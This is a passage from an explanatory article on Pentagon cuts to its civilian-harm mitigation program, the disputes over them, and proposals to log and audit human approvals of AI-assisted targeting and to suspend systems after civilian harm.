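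Saving money is a weak explanation for the cuts. Just Security reports that the Pentagon estimated in 2024 that meeting the plan's requirements would cost $72.8 million, and that its $1.5 trillion budget request for 2027 appears to contain no dedicated funding for the programme. The 2024 estimate equals about 0.005 per cent of that request.

The most damaging loss for investigators may be a database for recording reports of civilian harm in a standard form. The Army planned to start using it on 1 October 2025, but stopped the funding after finishing three of the five preliminary versions. According to the DoD Inspector General, the center now lacks the tool it needed for three of the nine purposes Congress had given it. The Army also stopped paying the instructors who trained red teams, which challenge a plan's assumptions and try to spot a misidentified target before the strike.

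In May the commander overseeing the war in Iran said the United States had no means of corroborating reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, according to The Intercept (2026). The abandoned database could have helped, but someone would still have had to gather evidence from a country where American investigators can't work.

Pentagon officials dispute parts of this account. The under secretary for policy said the center still had full-time staff and was operating, and therefore complied with the law. The Joint Staff objected to the criticism of the steering committee, but the inspector general replied that the Joint Staff had supplied no new evidence. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* quotes Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, telling an Army leader, "You are in violation of the law right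 now on civilian harm." The inspector general wrote more cautiously that the department "may not comply".

Wes Bryant, who led the center's assessments of civilian harm, considers the review a whitewash. He told The Intercept in July that the center had little or no influence over operations, or even knowledge of them. Bryant was one of more than 30 people forced out of the program, so he has a grievance, but he also knew the work well.

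None of this proves that the cuts caused the Minab strike or any other. The inspector general's evaluation covered October 2024 to September 2025, before the war with Iran began. The Pentagon also didn't keep good records before the cuts. In 2021 the inspector general found that Central Command followed the rules for choosing and striking targets, but that its reports on civilian casualties might contain errors and omissions. Because of those gaps, the command couldn't show that its units were following policy.

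The DoD Inspector General can still examine targeting itself, and in May announced an evaluation of how Southern Command, which covers Latin America, chooses its targets. But reviewing one command's process is very different from investigating each strike that may have killed civilians.

### What machine logs could prove

Software could also make careless approvals easier to prove. A commander who approves a target in a conversation may leave no record of what he looked at, but a targeting system could record when an approver opened a folder, which documents she read, what score the software gave and what she changed. ProPublica got its figure of 1.2 seconds from Cigna's internal records, and outsiders have no such records for the reviews in Gaza.

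Good logs would protect some approvers. If the log showed that an officer had asked for a new image and her superior had told her to go ahead without it, an investigator would have reason to look at the superior. An officer would struggle to claim that she had checked 200 folders if the log showed that she had opened none of them. The system would also have to record the orders and quotas she received, or she could become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures over which she had little control.

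A list of clicks also can't show why the software proposed a target. Joseph Chapa, a former military officer who studies military ethics, told the September congressional hearing that it can be difficult to reconstruct how a complex system reached a particular recommendation, Military Times reports. Engineers would have the best chance if the military kept the exact data and software version, so they could rerun the case. If the supplier had updated the system and nobody had saved the old version, a rerun might produce a different score and leave the original unexplained.

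People may also change their habits once they know investigators will read the logs. An officer who must open five documents before she can approve a target might click through all five without reading any. Auditors could test for this by occasionally planting an obvious contradiction in the fourth document.

The Pentagon doesn't have to tell Congress whether AI was involved in a strike that killed civilians. Its annual report on civilian casualties must describe investigations, but Amnesty International's Amanda Klasing told the hearing that it should also identify any part AI played. Amnesty's *USA/Iran* asked for the Minab inquiry to examine AI's possible role at each stage, from gathering intelligence to taking precautions, and for the results to be public. Detailed logs will go unread if the Pentagon isn't checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes, and Steven Feldstein asked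 at the hearing how far it was doing so.

The opinion article *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should suspend the system involved from similar missions until an independent review has examined the data and the approvals. It borrows the idea from software companies that halt new releases when a service fails too often. The suspension would give a command that wanted its software back a reason to finish the inquiry quickly, and it would not require anyone to prove first that an individual was guilty.

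Commanders would object that an enemy could try to trigger suspensions with false reports, or that losing the software mid-campaign could put their own troops and nearby civilians at risk. A narrower rule could suspend only the use of old database entries for fixed targets. Under that rule, after Minab, the military could still have attacked a launcher it was watching while somebody took new pictures of every building on the list.
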